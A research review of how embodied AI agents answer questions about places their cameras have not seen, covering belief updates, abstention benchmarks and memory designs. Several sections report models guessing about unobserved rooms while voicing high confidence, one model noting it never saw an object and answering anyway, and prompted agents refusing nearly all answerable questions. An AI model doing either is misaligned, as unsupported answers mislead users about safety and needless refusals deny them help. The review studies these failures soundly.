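# Checking embodied AI agents' answers about places they have not observed

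## The task and the ways a place can be unobserved

An embodied agent is a real or simulated robot that moves through a place and sees it through a camera. The term distinguishes these agents from systems that learn only from internet images and text. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu et al., 2021) describes embodied agents as learning through interaction, from a first-person view, and orders the field's main tasks by complexity: exploring a building, navigating it, and answering questions about it. In the last task, called embodied question answering (EQA), someone asks about a place and the agent answers from what it sees there, often after exploring. Typical questions are "What colour is the car?" and "Do we have canned tomatoes at home?"

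The answer now usually comes from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The model has learned a good deal about houses in general from its training, so it can give a plausible and sometimes correct answer about a room the agent's camera never entered.

### Origins of the task

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task under that name. The simulated agent starts at a random spot in a furnished house. It has one colour camera and a few basic movements, but no floor plan. The object it is asked about may well be out of sight, in which case the agent has to move before it can answer. The questions came from templates, with 50 kinds of object, such as kettles, to fill the slots. One template asked whether a given object is in a given room, but the first release, EQA v1, left it out. The 5,000-odd questions in EQA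 v1 all concern the location, colour or neighbours of a single object that does exist in the house, so an agent trained on them never had to establish that something was absent.

*IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) proposed interactive question answering, in which the agent can open and close fridges, cabinets, drawers and microwaves. Its dataset pairs 75,000 questions about simulated kitchens with varied arrangements of the objects, so a rule such as "apples are in the fridge" doesn't help the agent answer. The agent's memory is a map that stores, for each location, the objects detected there and whether the agent has inspected it. Without the second entry, the agent couldn't distinguish a shelf with no mug from a shelf it hadn't inspected.

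An agent can answer "yes" to an existence question as soon as it finds one matching object, but it can answer "no" only after a complete search. When the planner in *What Should I Do Now?* (2019) is asked whether there is a mug in the microwave, it only has to check the microwave. If the question is whether there is a mug in the room, it has to check the microwave, the fridge and all the drawers until it finds one.

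*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) widened the task to free-form questions that people wrote after watching tours of real homes and offices. It has two settings. In the episodic-memory setting, the agent answers from a fixed recording alone; the model case is smart glasses, which cannot move around on their own. In the active setting, the agent starts at a given position in a simulator and may gather more views before it answers. The benchmark has 1,636 questions for the episodic-memory setting, 557 of which are also used in the active setting. Researchers were still testing on those 557 in 2026, for instance in *Informative Viewpoint Selection for Episodic-Memory Embodied Question Answering using Omnidirectional Images*.

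In OpenEQA's active setting, the agent can navigate but cannot open doors or cabinets, so a good score is little evidence that it can answer questions about what is in a closed cupboard. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought manipulation back with 3,081 simulated tasks about things an agent cannot learn by looking from one spot, such as what a container holds or what changed while the agent was not watching.

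### Hidden state, history and belief

Suppose a household robot has seen the hall, the living room and 60% of the kitchen, but not the bathroom. It has taken a few hundred frames, each a camera image with its time and position, and none shows a kettle. Its owner asks, "Is the bathroom floor wet?" and "Is there a kettle in the house?"

The true condition of the house at time t is a state, xₜ. It includes the position of every object, the contents of every cupboard, the water on the bathroom floor and the robot's own location. The robot never has access to xₜ. It takes an action aₜ, the state becomes xₜ₊₁, and the camera returns an observation oₜ₊₁ that depends on the new state but shows only a small part of it. What the robot has to go on is the history of both:

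Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

*EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes active EQA in these terms and adds that an agent rarely keeps its whole history, Hₜ. Instead it keeps a record, Mₜ, which is a reduced version of that history and may be a selection of frames, a map, a list of objects or a page of notes. A kettle can appear in Hₜ but be missing from Mₜ, in which case the robot has observed the kettle but can no longer use that observation to answer.

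The general theory of acting under such conditions is the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) gave the standard account of it for artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, a reward function, a transition function and an observation function. The transition function T(x, a, x′) gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′. The observation function O(x′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to x′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

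From these the robot can compute a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. After each action and observation it replaces b with a new belief b′:

b′(x′) = O(x′, a, o) · Σₓ T(x, a, x′) b(x) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which the actual observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the robot can choose its next action without keeping the history.

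Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for cells 1 to 4. The robot then doesn't see the goal, which rules out cell 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although it has only seen cells that look alike.

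The same arithmetic applies to the kettle, and is simpler because the kettle doesn't move. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot began with a probability of 0.8 that the house has a kettle, that any kettle is in open view in the kitchen and equally likely to be anywhere in it, and that the robot never misses a kettle in view. After the robot has seen 60% of the kitchen, the chance that it has not seen a kettle is 0.4 if the house has one and 1 if it doesn't. If the robot has not seen one by then, the probability that the house has a kettle falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.62.

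A frame of the kitchen is about equally likely whether the bathroom floor is wet or dry, so the update leaves the belief about that floor almost unchanged from before the robot took its first frame.

VLM-based agents do not generally carry out this calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that their methods require listing every state, and a house has far too many states for that. A VLM instead turns the question and some images directly into an answer. The belief is still a useful standard of comparison, since it determines how much a given history should change a careful reasoner's view.

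### Four ways of being unobserved

Here, a place is "unobserved" if it does not appear in any frame the agent has taken. This can happen for different reasons, which determine what the agent could do about it.

The simplest case is a place the robot has never visited, such as the bathroom. The far 40% of the kitchen also counts because the camera has not shown it, even though the robot has been in the room. Moving the camera is enough to observe either place if the way is open. Li and colleagues call such a move viewpoint acquisition. It changes the camera's view without changing anything else in the world.

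Other things are hidden in places the robot has already seen. A kettle may be in a closed cupboard in a well-photographed part of the kitchen. Driving around the room will not reveal it, so the robot has to open the cupboard. Li and colleagues call this physical intervention, an action that changes the state of the world and provides evidence through its result. An object behind a sofa is an easier case, because a different viewpoint may be enough. The explored share of a room, the fraction its frames have shown, can therefore reach 100% without the frames showing whether there is a kettle.

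Some things the robot saw earlier may have changed since. If the robot photographed a dry hall floor at nine and its owner asks about that floor at noon, the photo is evidence of the floor's state at nine. How reliable it is at noon depends on the kind of fact. Walls stay in place for years, kettles perhaps for days, and puddles for minutes. In the POMDP, the transition function models this by spreading the belief out again until a new observation arrives. Test sets have been slow to include this problem. *Gaussian Episodic Memory for Long-Term Spatiotemporal Reasoning* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for the episodic-memory setting assume a single visit to an unchanging scene. On benchmarks that do test extended interaction, current models have trouble updating their knowledge of the world. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model with its full history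 available, averaged a success rate of 64.2%.

Finally, a question can concern a time when the agent was not present. For example, someone might ask a robot that was switched on at noon, "Was the bathroom floor wet this morning?" or "Who last used the kettle?" Going back to look will update a stale observation, but it cannot show the robot what the bathroom looked like at eight that morning. The robot can only find traces, such as a damp mat, or consult another source, such as a person who was there.

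These conditions can combine, as when the unvisited bathroom contains a closed cabinet. One recent, clear frame of a kettle would be enough for the robot to answer "yes" to the kettle question. To answer "no", it would have to account for the unvisited rooms, the closed cupboards and the chance that somebody has carried a kettle into the living room since it looked.

### Where an answer can come from

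The robot can answer from its current view, its record, inference, or a prior. The simplest case is a kettle in front of the camera when the question is asked. If the kettle is instead in a stored frame or on an earlier list of objects, the answer comes from the record, and its reliability depends on how well the entry was stored and how old it is.

An inference uses something observed to draw a conclusion about something unobserved. For example, if the hall frames show wet footprints leading away from the bathroom door, the bathroom floor is much more likely to be wet, even though no frame shows it. A prior is what one would expect before looking at this house, such as that kitchens usually have kettles and that bathroom floors are dry most of the day.

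Inference and prior are easy to confuse because both produce claims about things no frame shows, and a VLM will phrase them alike. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the robot's frames with frames of a different house. An answer by inference should change when the footprints disappear, while an answer from the prior would stay the same.

Models can answer many questions about a place correctly from priors alone. Das and colleagues tried to limit this by discarding questions whose answers hardly vary between houses, such as which room the refrigerator is in. They dropped questions with a normalised entropy below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the answer is the same in every house and 1 means all answers are equally common. This filter is fairly mild, since a question with two possible answers survives even if the more common one holds in 88% of houses. On OpenEQA in 2024, GPT-4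 scored 33.5% without any images, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4V, which was given frames, and 86.8% for people.

### Correct, supported and calibrated

An answer is correct if it matches the true state of the place at the time in question. It is supported if the agent's own observations are enough to establish it. High probability alone does not make an answer supported. If 95% of bathroom floors are dry, a robot that has never seen the bathroom may rightly put 95% on "dry" without having observed anything relevant. A workable test is whether someone with different expectations about bathrooms would reach the same answer from the same frames.

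Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A robot that visits a thousand such houses, never enters a bathroom, and answers "dry, 95%" each time is well calibrated if about 950 of its answers are correct, even though none is supported. The other 50 or so answers are wrong, and the robot's calibration is little help to the owners of those houses.

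Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer cannot check whether it is correct, because that requires knowing the true state, which is what the question was about. Checking calibration requires many answers with known outcomes. But they can immediately check whether the frames support the answer.

An agent's answers can be correct without being supported by what it observed, as Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show in *Answering Without Arriving*. They sent a VLM agent through simulated houses towards a target object in 200 episodes, then asked it 800 multiple-choice questions about what lay along a reference route. The agent never reached a target. It travelled about a metre on average and usually got stuck, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Its own travel added almost nothing, since the same model scored 45.4% with no images, using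 only the question, the answer choices and the name of the target's room. The score rose to 57.4% when the researchers drove the agent along the reference route and gave it the relevant frames, so the route did contain useful evidence.

Whether an answer is supported also depends on which frames are available. In some questions, Garg and colleagues ask whether an object had dropped out of view by the end of the route, and cite as evidence only the first and last frames in which it was visible. Those frames show that the object was present, but they cannot establish that it was out of view later, even when "yes, it disappeared" is the correct answer and the full sequence of frames would prove it.

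Some recent benchmarks therefore score evidence along with answers. *JRDB-AVR* (2026) has a combined score that counts a question only if the agent both answers correctly and picks out the right object in the image. Li and colleagues report that their system scored 63.1 on a navigation benchmark for answers alone, but 41.6 when the scoring also took into account whether the agent's observations supported the answer. They also ran their system on Hong and colleagues' simulated tasks and had a second model grade the images available when the agent answered. Their method reduced the total number of errors, but errors made with relevant evidence in view became more common.

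The evidence so far suggests that an agent's stated confidence does not reliably distinguish its supported answers from the rest. Hong and colleagues compared models with people on their hidden-property tasks. People looked for viewpoints that might prove them wrong and revised their answers when they found one. The models settled on an answer early and reported uniformly high confidence, whether the evidence was good or poor.

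## Deciding whether the question can be answered at all

Checking an answer against the frames only makes sense if the question has an answer the agent could find. "What colour is the kettle on the piano?" has no answer in a house without a piano. "Is the bathroom floor wet?" has one, but the robot from the previous section would have to drive to the bathroom to find it. An agent that treats the two questions alike will either keep searching for a piano that isn't there or refuse to answer a question it could have answered in a minute.

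### Four checks and four replies

The agent should first check the question's premise. If the question assumes there is a kettle on the piano, and the agent has seen that the piano is bare, it should say there is no kettle there. Next, it should check which object the question refers to. If the owner asks what is on the white cabinet and the house has three, the agent should ask which one. It should then check whether a camera could show the answer without anyone touching anything. A camera can't show the temperature of the tea or who drank it, and a robot without an arm can't see inside a closed drawer. In these cases, the agent should decline and say what it lacks. Finally, it should check whether it has been to the place the question is about. If it hasn't, and the way is open, it should go and look. An agent working from a fixed recording can't do that, so it should decline and mention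 that the recording never shows the room.

These checks depend on one another. If the owner mentions "the kettle in the bathroom" and the robot hasn't seen the bathroom, it can't tell whether the premise is true. The premise check therefore needs a third result, "not yet known", which sends the agent to look before it corrects anyone. The prompts for text models in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) don't include this result. One prompt has a model list a question's presuppositions, and another has it label each with the single word "true" or "false". In a half-explored house, a robot using these prompts would have to label claims about rooms it has never entered. The paper's main finding, given in its subtitle, is that weak checking of presuppositions makes ordinary question answering worse. The same problem arises when the agent checks whether a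 description fits only one object, since the only white cabinet in the frames may be one of three in the house.

A model that notices a fault in a question may still not give the right reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested text models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. The models could recognise ambiguity but rarely asked which reading the user meant.

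### AbstainEQA

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or the question is faulty. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced AbstainEQA, the main test of abstention for embodied agents. People wrote the faulty questions in AbstainEQA, while vision-language models wrote those in NoisyEQA (2024), an earlier set from the same group.

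One study first measured how often people ask questions that an embodied agent can't answer from what it has observed. Fifty non-experts watched first-person videos of indoor spaces and wrote 500 questions for an imagined robot. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the video. If both concluded that they couldn't, the question counted as needing abstention. If their answers conflicted, a third annotator decided, and any case still unresolved also counted as needing abstention. By this method, 32.4% of the questions needed abstention.

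That rate is probably only a rough guide to what a household robot would face. The participants had just watched the video, so they had little reason to ask about rooms it left out, while an owner calling from work might ask mostly about rooms the robot had not seen. The supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* also links vaguer questions to less education, but its chart gives the share of participants with doctorates as 26% and its text gives it as 6%.

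Wu and colleagues sorted the faulty questions into five categories. For each category, the table gives an example, the appropriate reply, and the abstention recall (the share of such questions declined) for the best model and for human participants.

| Category | Example | Suitable reply | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | What a teddy bear on the bed is made of, when there is none | Correct the premise | 39.7% | 94.2% |
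| Referential underspecification | What is on "the white cabinet", when there are several | Ask which one | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Actionability limitation | What is inside a closed box | Decline | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table | Decline | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Preference dependence | Whether a painting is beautiful | Decline | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All | | | 42.79% | 91.17% |

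The full set pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones from OpenEQA. In one example, "the white object on the wall above the TV" refers to an air conditioner, while "the object on the wall" could be any of several things. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was an abstention, counting clarifying questions and corrected premises but not hedged guesses. It caught 85% of the abstentions that humans had labeled, so the models' true recall may be slightly higher than reported.

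The other five models did worse than Gemini. GPT-5 declined 22.19% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.04%. Nobody had told the models they could abstain, so these results describe their default behaviour. The 4.4% for ambiguous referents is the most worrying figure for a household robot. If a model picks one of three cabinets without saying so, its answer can be right about that cabinet but wrong about the one the owner meant, and the owner has no way to notice.

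Agents also waste movement on faulty questions. On 184 question pairs in the active setting, an exploring agent reached its target 77.2% of the time when the question was sound and 61.4% when it was faulty, and it processed 43% more frames for the faulty questions. Wu and colleagues also compared path lengths in 100 successful runs. Based on the percentages in their supplement, the agent took a longer path than it did for the sound version of the question in 10 of the 13 runs where the information was unavailable and 10 of the 14 that called for physical interaction. It took a shorter path in 18 of the 35 runs with an ambiguous referent. The agent apparently kept looking when no viewpoint could provide the evidence, but tended to stop early when the question was ambiguous and it could have asked which object the user meant.

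### The unvisited bathroom

The paper opens with an elderly user who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The agent has never been in the bathroom but replies that the floor is dry. The example illustrates the danger well, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five categories as the main text defines them. Four don't apply because the user's premise is sound, only one bathroom is in question, wetness isn't a matter of taste, and looking at the floor requires no manipulation. The fifth is information unavailability, which the main text divides into a spatial and a temporal kind. In the spatial kind, the agent may have seen the relevant scene but lacks measurable cues, as with the area of a bedroom. In the temporal kind, the event happened outside the recording. Neither kind covers a room the agent has never entered.

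The longer prompt in the supplement defines the category more broadly, as any case where the required visual evidence is missing, which does include the bathroom. But the test questions probably contain few cases like it. Annotators wrote each question after watching the video and marked the frames that show why the agent should abstain, and no frame can show that for a room the camera never entered. A high score on AbstainEQA would therefore be weak evidence that an agent handles unvisited rooms well.

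The right reply also depends on what the agent can do and what it has recorded. An agent that has only a fixed recording should decline to answer a question about the bathroom, but one that can move should go there and look. Similarly, an agent that can only look cannot find out what is in a closed fridge, whereas the agents in Gordon and colleagues' kitchens could open the door. No question is unanswerable for every agent, except perhaps questions about taste.

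### What more caution costs

Wu and colleagues tried to make the models more careful with either a short prompt mentioning that a question may require abstention or a long one that describes all five categories and forbids guessing. With the short prompt, the recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but its precision, the share of its refusals that were justified, fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Its accuracy in separating answerable from unanswerable questions stayed at about 60%, so the prompt made the model more reluctant to answer without making it better at recognising which questions were unanswerable.

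The long prompt had a more extreme effect on an exploring agent in the active setting. Its recall was 99.5%, higher than people's, but its precision was only 49.9%. With 184 questions of each kind, this means the agent refused 183 of the unanswerable questions and all 184 of the answerable ones, which makes it useless.

Precision also depends on how many unanswerable questions a test contains. Let R be recall, F the share of answerable questions the agent wrongly refuses, and π the share of all questions that are unanswerable. Then

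precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Half of AbstainEQA is unanswerable, so π is 0.5. For the 7B model without a prompt, recall (R) is 0.286 and precision is 0.769, which makes F about 0.086. If R and F stayed the same at the survey's rate of π = 0.324, precision would be 0.324 × 0.286 / (0.324 × 0.286 + 0.676 × 0.086), or about 61%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other published results. Wu and colleagues measured recall and precision on the balanced set, and the other two columns are calculated from those measurements.

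| Who answered | Recall | Answerable questions refused | Precision, balanced set | Precision at the survey's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no prompt | 28.6% | 8.6% | 76.9% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 75.9% | 57.6% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5, told to abstain | 86.5% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to abstain | 76.3% | 19.3% | 79.8% | 65% |
| GPT-5, told to abstain | 69.6% | 11.1% | 86.2% | 75% |
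| People | 92.0% | 5.5% | 94.4% | 89% |

Out of 1,000 household questions, the 7B model with the short prompt would refuse about 246 of the 324 unanswerable ones and 389 of the 676 it should have answered. Most of its refusals would be mistakes, and an owner would soon ignore them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do much better when prompted, so their 22% and 43% recall without a prompt understated what they could do.

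A refusal is also more useful if it comes with the right reason, since the reason determines whether the agent should correct the user, ask a question or give up. Human annotators found that GPT-5 gave the right reason in 83% of its refusals, Gemini in 78% and Claude in 67%. Claude has higher recall than the other two, but multiplying recall by these rates suggests that each model refuses for the right reason on only 58 to 60% of unanswerable questions, if the rates apply to all its justified refusals.

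Longer reasoning hasn't helped models much in declining unanswerable questions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL declined 31.3% of them in its ordinary version and 21.7% in its "thinking" version. *AbstentionBench* also found that fine-tuning text models for reasoning often made them worse at abstaining.

Grading questions in pairs is one defence against misleading scores. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a benchmark, MM-UPD, that gives credit only if a model both answers the solvable version of a question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always refuses or never refuses therefore scores zero. AbstainEQA's pairs would allow the same scoring. The 7B model with the short prompt could then score at most 42.4%, because it attempted only that share of the answerable questions.

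### Newer models, and when guessing pays

*Seeking in Space* (2026) tests more recent models in a situation much closer to the unvisited bathroom. The models explore a place and then answer spatial questions about it. For answerable questions, the paper compares how often a model declined when the evidence was in view with how often it declined when it had never found the evidence. A model that accurately tracked what it had seen would decline only when it had not found the evidence.

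GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to this and also declined 84.1% of the questions that had no answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku declined only 32 to 42% of the questions for which they never found the evidence, while Claude Opus and Sonnet hardly ever declined. Some open models declined no more often without the evidence than with it. GLM-4.6V declined about 30% of the time in either case, and Cambrian-S and Kimi-VL declined more often when they had the evidence.

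Claude Opus often had the information it needed to decline. In 37.4% of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway, sometimes labelling the answer a guess. The scoring encouraged this, because declining an answerable question earned nothing. Opus got the highest score of any model in active exploration, even though it declined no unanswerable questions.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −c. If an agent is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c, so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). When c is 0, as on many benchmarks, any guess is worth making. For the elderly user, being told that a wet floor is dry might be 50 times as bad as a correct answer is good, so the robot should answer "dry" only if it is more than 98% sure. The prior that 95% of bathroom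 floors are dry isn't enough. Whoever deploys the agent has to choose c, and a benchmark that sets it to 0 can't show whether the agent would respect that choice.

Results from still images also suggest that models are worse at knowing when to abstain if evidence is partial than if it is missing. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested three leading VLMs on 2,079 samples. The models tended to abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of evidence that was degraded or contradictory. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that eight models were not cautious enough about objects hidden behind others. Fine-tuning reduced their errors, mostly by making them abstain more often. A robot's camera frames contain many partly hidden objects, so handling partial evidence well matters more for a robot than noticing a blank image.

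### Why fine-tuning looked successful

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. Its recall rose from 26.9% to 83.3%, and this time precision rose too, from 77.7% to 89.1%. Accuracy reached 86.5%, compared with 79.3% for GPT-5 with a prompt. These figures alone make the problem look closer to solved than it is.

They then replaced the model's images with random ones, and accuracy barely changed, at 85.9%. A version trained on text alone matched the original at 86.5%. A very simple classifier with no access to images also scored 85.9%. It counts the words in a question, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and adds up the evidence for each label.

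People who write questions that need abstention often use words such as "who" and "design", which are rare in the other questions, so a classifier can learn which words go with a refusal. The fine-tuned model did much the same. When Wu and colleagues asked it what the painting on the wall depicts, it asked which painting they meant, whether the room had three paintings or one. It also answered that it did not know the brand of a monitor with a visible HP logo.

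Pairing each question with several scenes, and making it answerable in half of them, would expose systems that rely on the question's wording, because a text-only classifier could do no better than chance. Wu and colleagues propose building such a set. Until it exists, an accuracy in the mid-80s on AbstainEQA could mean that a system has learned to check the scene, or only that it has learned how annotators phrase questions. Similar shortcuts exist in question sets without any unanswerable questions.

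### Semantic Flip

Na, Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Semantic Flip* (2026). They start with answerable questions, each paired with a video that contains the answer, and alter either the question or the video so that the question can no longer be answered. In Q-Flip, a language model rewrites the question with an ambiguous noun, a false premise or a subjective judgement. In V-Flip, software picks out the noun in the question, a detector finds that object in the video frames, and an image model paints over it. The correct response to every altered pair is to abstain.

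A VLM with fixed weights then turns each question-video pair into a list of numbers. A small neural network, the gate, learns to turn those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the agent declines to answer if the score is above 0.5. The VLM that produces the answers doesn't change, so developers can add the gate to an existing system.

On 380 AbstainEQA questions, half of them unanswerable, the gate scored 0.711 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A prompted 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.675 at best. The gap is less impressive given that an agent that refused all 380 questions would score 0.667 and that, according to the paper's appendix, the gate's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.694 with only the long prompt. The gate refused 82% of the unanswerable questions, but also 48% of the answerable ones.

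Its results were far better on SpaceReject, a new test in which a robot must give the location of something in a long video of a campus. Refusing matters more here because the robot may lead a person to whatever coordinates it gives. The test has 135 answerable questions and 135 unanswerable ones, 68 about objects that never appear and 67 about properties a camera can't record, such as temperature. The gate scored 0.956, compared with 0.887 for the best prompt, and wrongly refused only 3% of answerable questions.

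It isn't clear how much of the gate's performance depends on the video. The unanswerable questions were first drafted by Claude, while the answerable ones came from an existing dataset, so their wording may differ. The wording of a question about temperature is enough to show that video can't answer it. Na and colleagues don't report a text-only version of the gate, which is the test that the fine-tuned models failed, but they do report training the gate on each kind of pair separately. With about 270 training examples in each case, it scored 0.937 when trained on Q-Flip alone and 0.687 when trained on V-Flip alone. V-Flip is the only kind in which the wording doesn't help. This difference would be expected if the gate relied mainly on wording, although training on V-Flip alone also leaves it unprepared for questions about temperature.

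The labels may be based on an incomplete check of the video. According to the main text, three robotics specialists checked every unanswerable question against the recorded video, but the appendix describes one author checking captions and a sample of frames. An object that appeared briefly between sampled frames could have been missed and treated as absent.

Na and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's single score doesn't show whether the question is faulty or the object is missing from the video. Even with a perfect gate, the agent would know to withhold an answer, but not whether to correct the user, ask which object they meant, or go and look.

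### SEER-Bench

SEER-Bench, introduced in *Vision to Geometry* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2025), gives an agent a series of tasks in each of 60 simulated homes, and 40% of the tasks are impossible. The unanswerable questions are of four types: the object isn't in the home, the room doesn't exist, the object is in a different room, or the object has a different colour or state from the one mentioned. All four types rest on a false premise, which the agent can reject only after looking in the right places.

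The 3DSPMR system maps the floor area its camera has captured. When its VLM proposes an answer, the system checks how much of each relevant room has been explored, and if the share is too low, it rejects the answer and keeps exploring. If the relevant rooms are well explored and the VLM still has no answer, the system looks for other rooms that might matter. It calls the question unanswerable only when no such rooms remain unexplored. The system can therefore treat an answer as "not yet known", which a plain true-or-false premise check cannot do. Setting the threshold to give a known error rate is a separate problem of calibrated stopping.

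With GPT-5 as the judge, 3DSPMR scored 48.8% on the questions, compared with 39.1% for a version without the map-based checks and exploration, and 33.5% for the best earlier system. On a parallel set of navigation tasks, removing only the check on how much had been explored reduced success from 68.0% to 56.3%.

The scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they measure neither recall nor the rate of false refusals. Two of the five questions in each test series are unanswerable. An agent that never moved and always replied that the home has no such object or room could score up to 40%, if the judge accepted that wording. That would beat every earlier system in the comparison and come within nine points of 3DSPMR's score. Some questions are also about things that almost no home contains, such as a carriage or a sauna, and a model can reject those using only its prior knowledge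 of homes.

Explored share also leaves out the contents of closed cupboards, so 3DSPMR could wrongly conclude that a house has no kettle.

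## Keeping a record of what the agent saw

3DSPMR can distinguish "absent" from "not looked" only because it keeps a map of the floor area its camera has shown. Many agents keep less, and anything an agent discards during its run is unavailable to anyone who later checks its answer.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose the robot's record of the kitchen is a list of detected objects: fridge, sink, toaster, table, four chairs. Its owner asks whether there is a kettle in the kitchen. The list could lack a kettle because the camera showed every worktop and there wasn't one. But the list would look the same if the camera had never turned towards the far worktop, or if the object detector had missed a kettle in plain view.

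The earlier kettle calculation was for a robot that never misses a kettle in view, so a full tour of the kitchen without finding one would cut the probability of a kettle from 0.8 to 0. If the detector misses one visible kettle in five, the same tour could produce the same list of objects but would lower the probability only to 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1), or 0.44.

An absent kettle produces no detection to store, so the record has to mark the space that the camera showed to be empty. It should also keep the frames, so that a person or a second model can check them for objects the detector missed. Each frame needs the camera's position and direction, to identify which kitchen it shows, and a time, so that people can judge whether it is still good evidence. Finally, the record has to identify objects across frames. If frames 40 and 200 both show a kettle, the robot has to determine whether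 it is the same one before it can count kettles or detect that somebody has moved one.

It can be hard to tell whether a newly detected object is already in the record. *GraphPad* (Ali, Nair and colleagues, 2025) treats two detections as the same object if at least two of three conditions hold: the images look alike, the captions mean nearly the same thing, and more than 40% of the new detection's 3D points lie within 5 cm of the earlier object. Under this rule, a mug can still count as the same object after someone moves it. But two identical chairs at opposite ends of a table also meet the first two conditions, so the record could list only one of them.

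To mark the space already seen, Cai and colleagues draw rays from the camera's position across a top-down grid and mark the visible cells. If C is the set of marked cells and S the set of cells in a room, the explored share of the room is

η = |C ∩ S| / |S|

The grid is flat, so a single cell covers the floor and any worktop or shelf above it. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the space into small cubes up to a height of 3.5 m. It counts a point on the floor as explored only when the whole column of cubes above it has been explored. This rule is safer for questions about objects high up, such as a kettle on a high shelf.

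### The main forms of record

The simplest record is a sample of frames. The agent might keep every tenth image and delete the rest, so a kettle visible only between two samples is missing from the record. To query the record, someone gives a VLM the frames and the question. The agent doesn't have to decide beforehand which objects matter, but it has no frames from places it never went. One task in *FindingDory*, a memory benchmark by Yadav, Ali and colleagues (2025), is to go to a room that the agent did not visit the day before. The models respond by choosing a frame to return to, and no choice can be right because every frame comes from somewhere the agent had been.

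A 3D map does include places the robot has not visited. The robot uses depth images to mark each small cube of space as free, occupied or unexplored. It can then use the map to plan routes and find frontiers, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. The map usually doesn't record what things look like, so a kettle appears only as occupied space on a worktop. Some maps attach visual features to every point, so they can be searched for "kettle". Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Mem* that such maps require more resources as the explored area grows and that current models reason poorly over 3D data.

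A scene graph stores objects and rooms as nodes, and relations such as "on" or "in" as links. *GraphEQA* (Saxena, Buchanan et al., 2024) builds one as the robot moves. It adds each frontier as a node and links it to up to three objects within 2 m, so an agent looking for a kettle can choose the frontier next to the cooker. The graph drops most visual detail, so a separate model scores the images against keywords from the question, and the system keeps the two best. A VLM then receives the graph as text, the two images and the current view.

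This works for one question at a time, because the two images kept for a question about the sofa probably won't help with a later one about the kettle. The graph also mixes observation with inference, since a language model names each room by guessing where its objects are most likely to be found. The graph might record an office corner with a toaster and a kettle as a kitchen. The prompt does include a warning to the VLM that the graph may be wrong or incomplete, and an instruction to look for visual confirmation.

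GraphPad lets the VLM repair the graph after the question arrives. Each object node lists the frames in which the object is visible, and a log gives the room and visible objects for every stored frame. If the graph has no kettle, the VLM can pick a promising kitchen frame and call a function that searches that frame for one. The function adds whatever it finds to the graph, with a note. The VLM must support its final answer with both a frame and a note, so a later checker can start with those.

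3D-Mem uses images as its main entries. It first looks for one frame that shows every detected object. If there isn't one, it splits the objects into two groups by their position on the floor plan and repeats the search for each group, splitting further until each group fits in a single frame. If several frames show the whole group, it keeps the one with the most objects. It calls the chosen frames memory snapshots and assigns each object to exactly one of them. It also keeps a frontier snapshot of the view towards each unexplored area. For a query, a VLM picks the object categories most relevant to the question from a list, and the system passes on only the memory snapshots that show objects in those categories.

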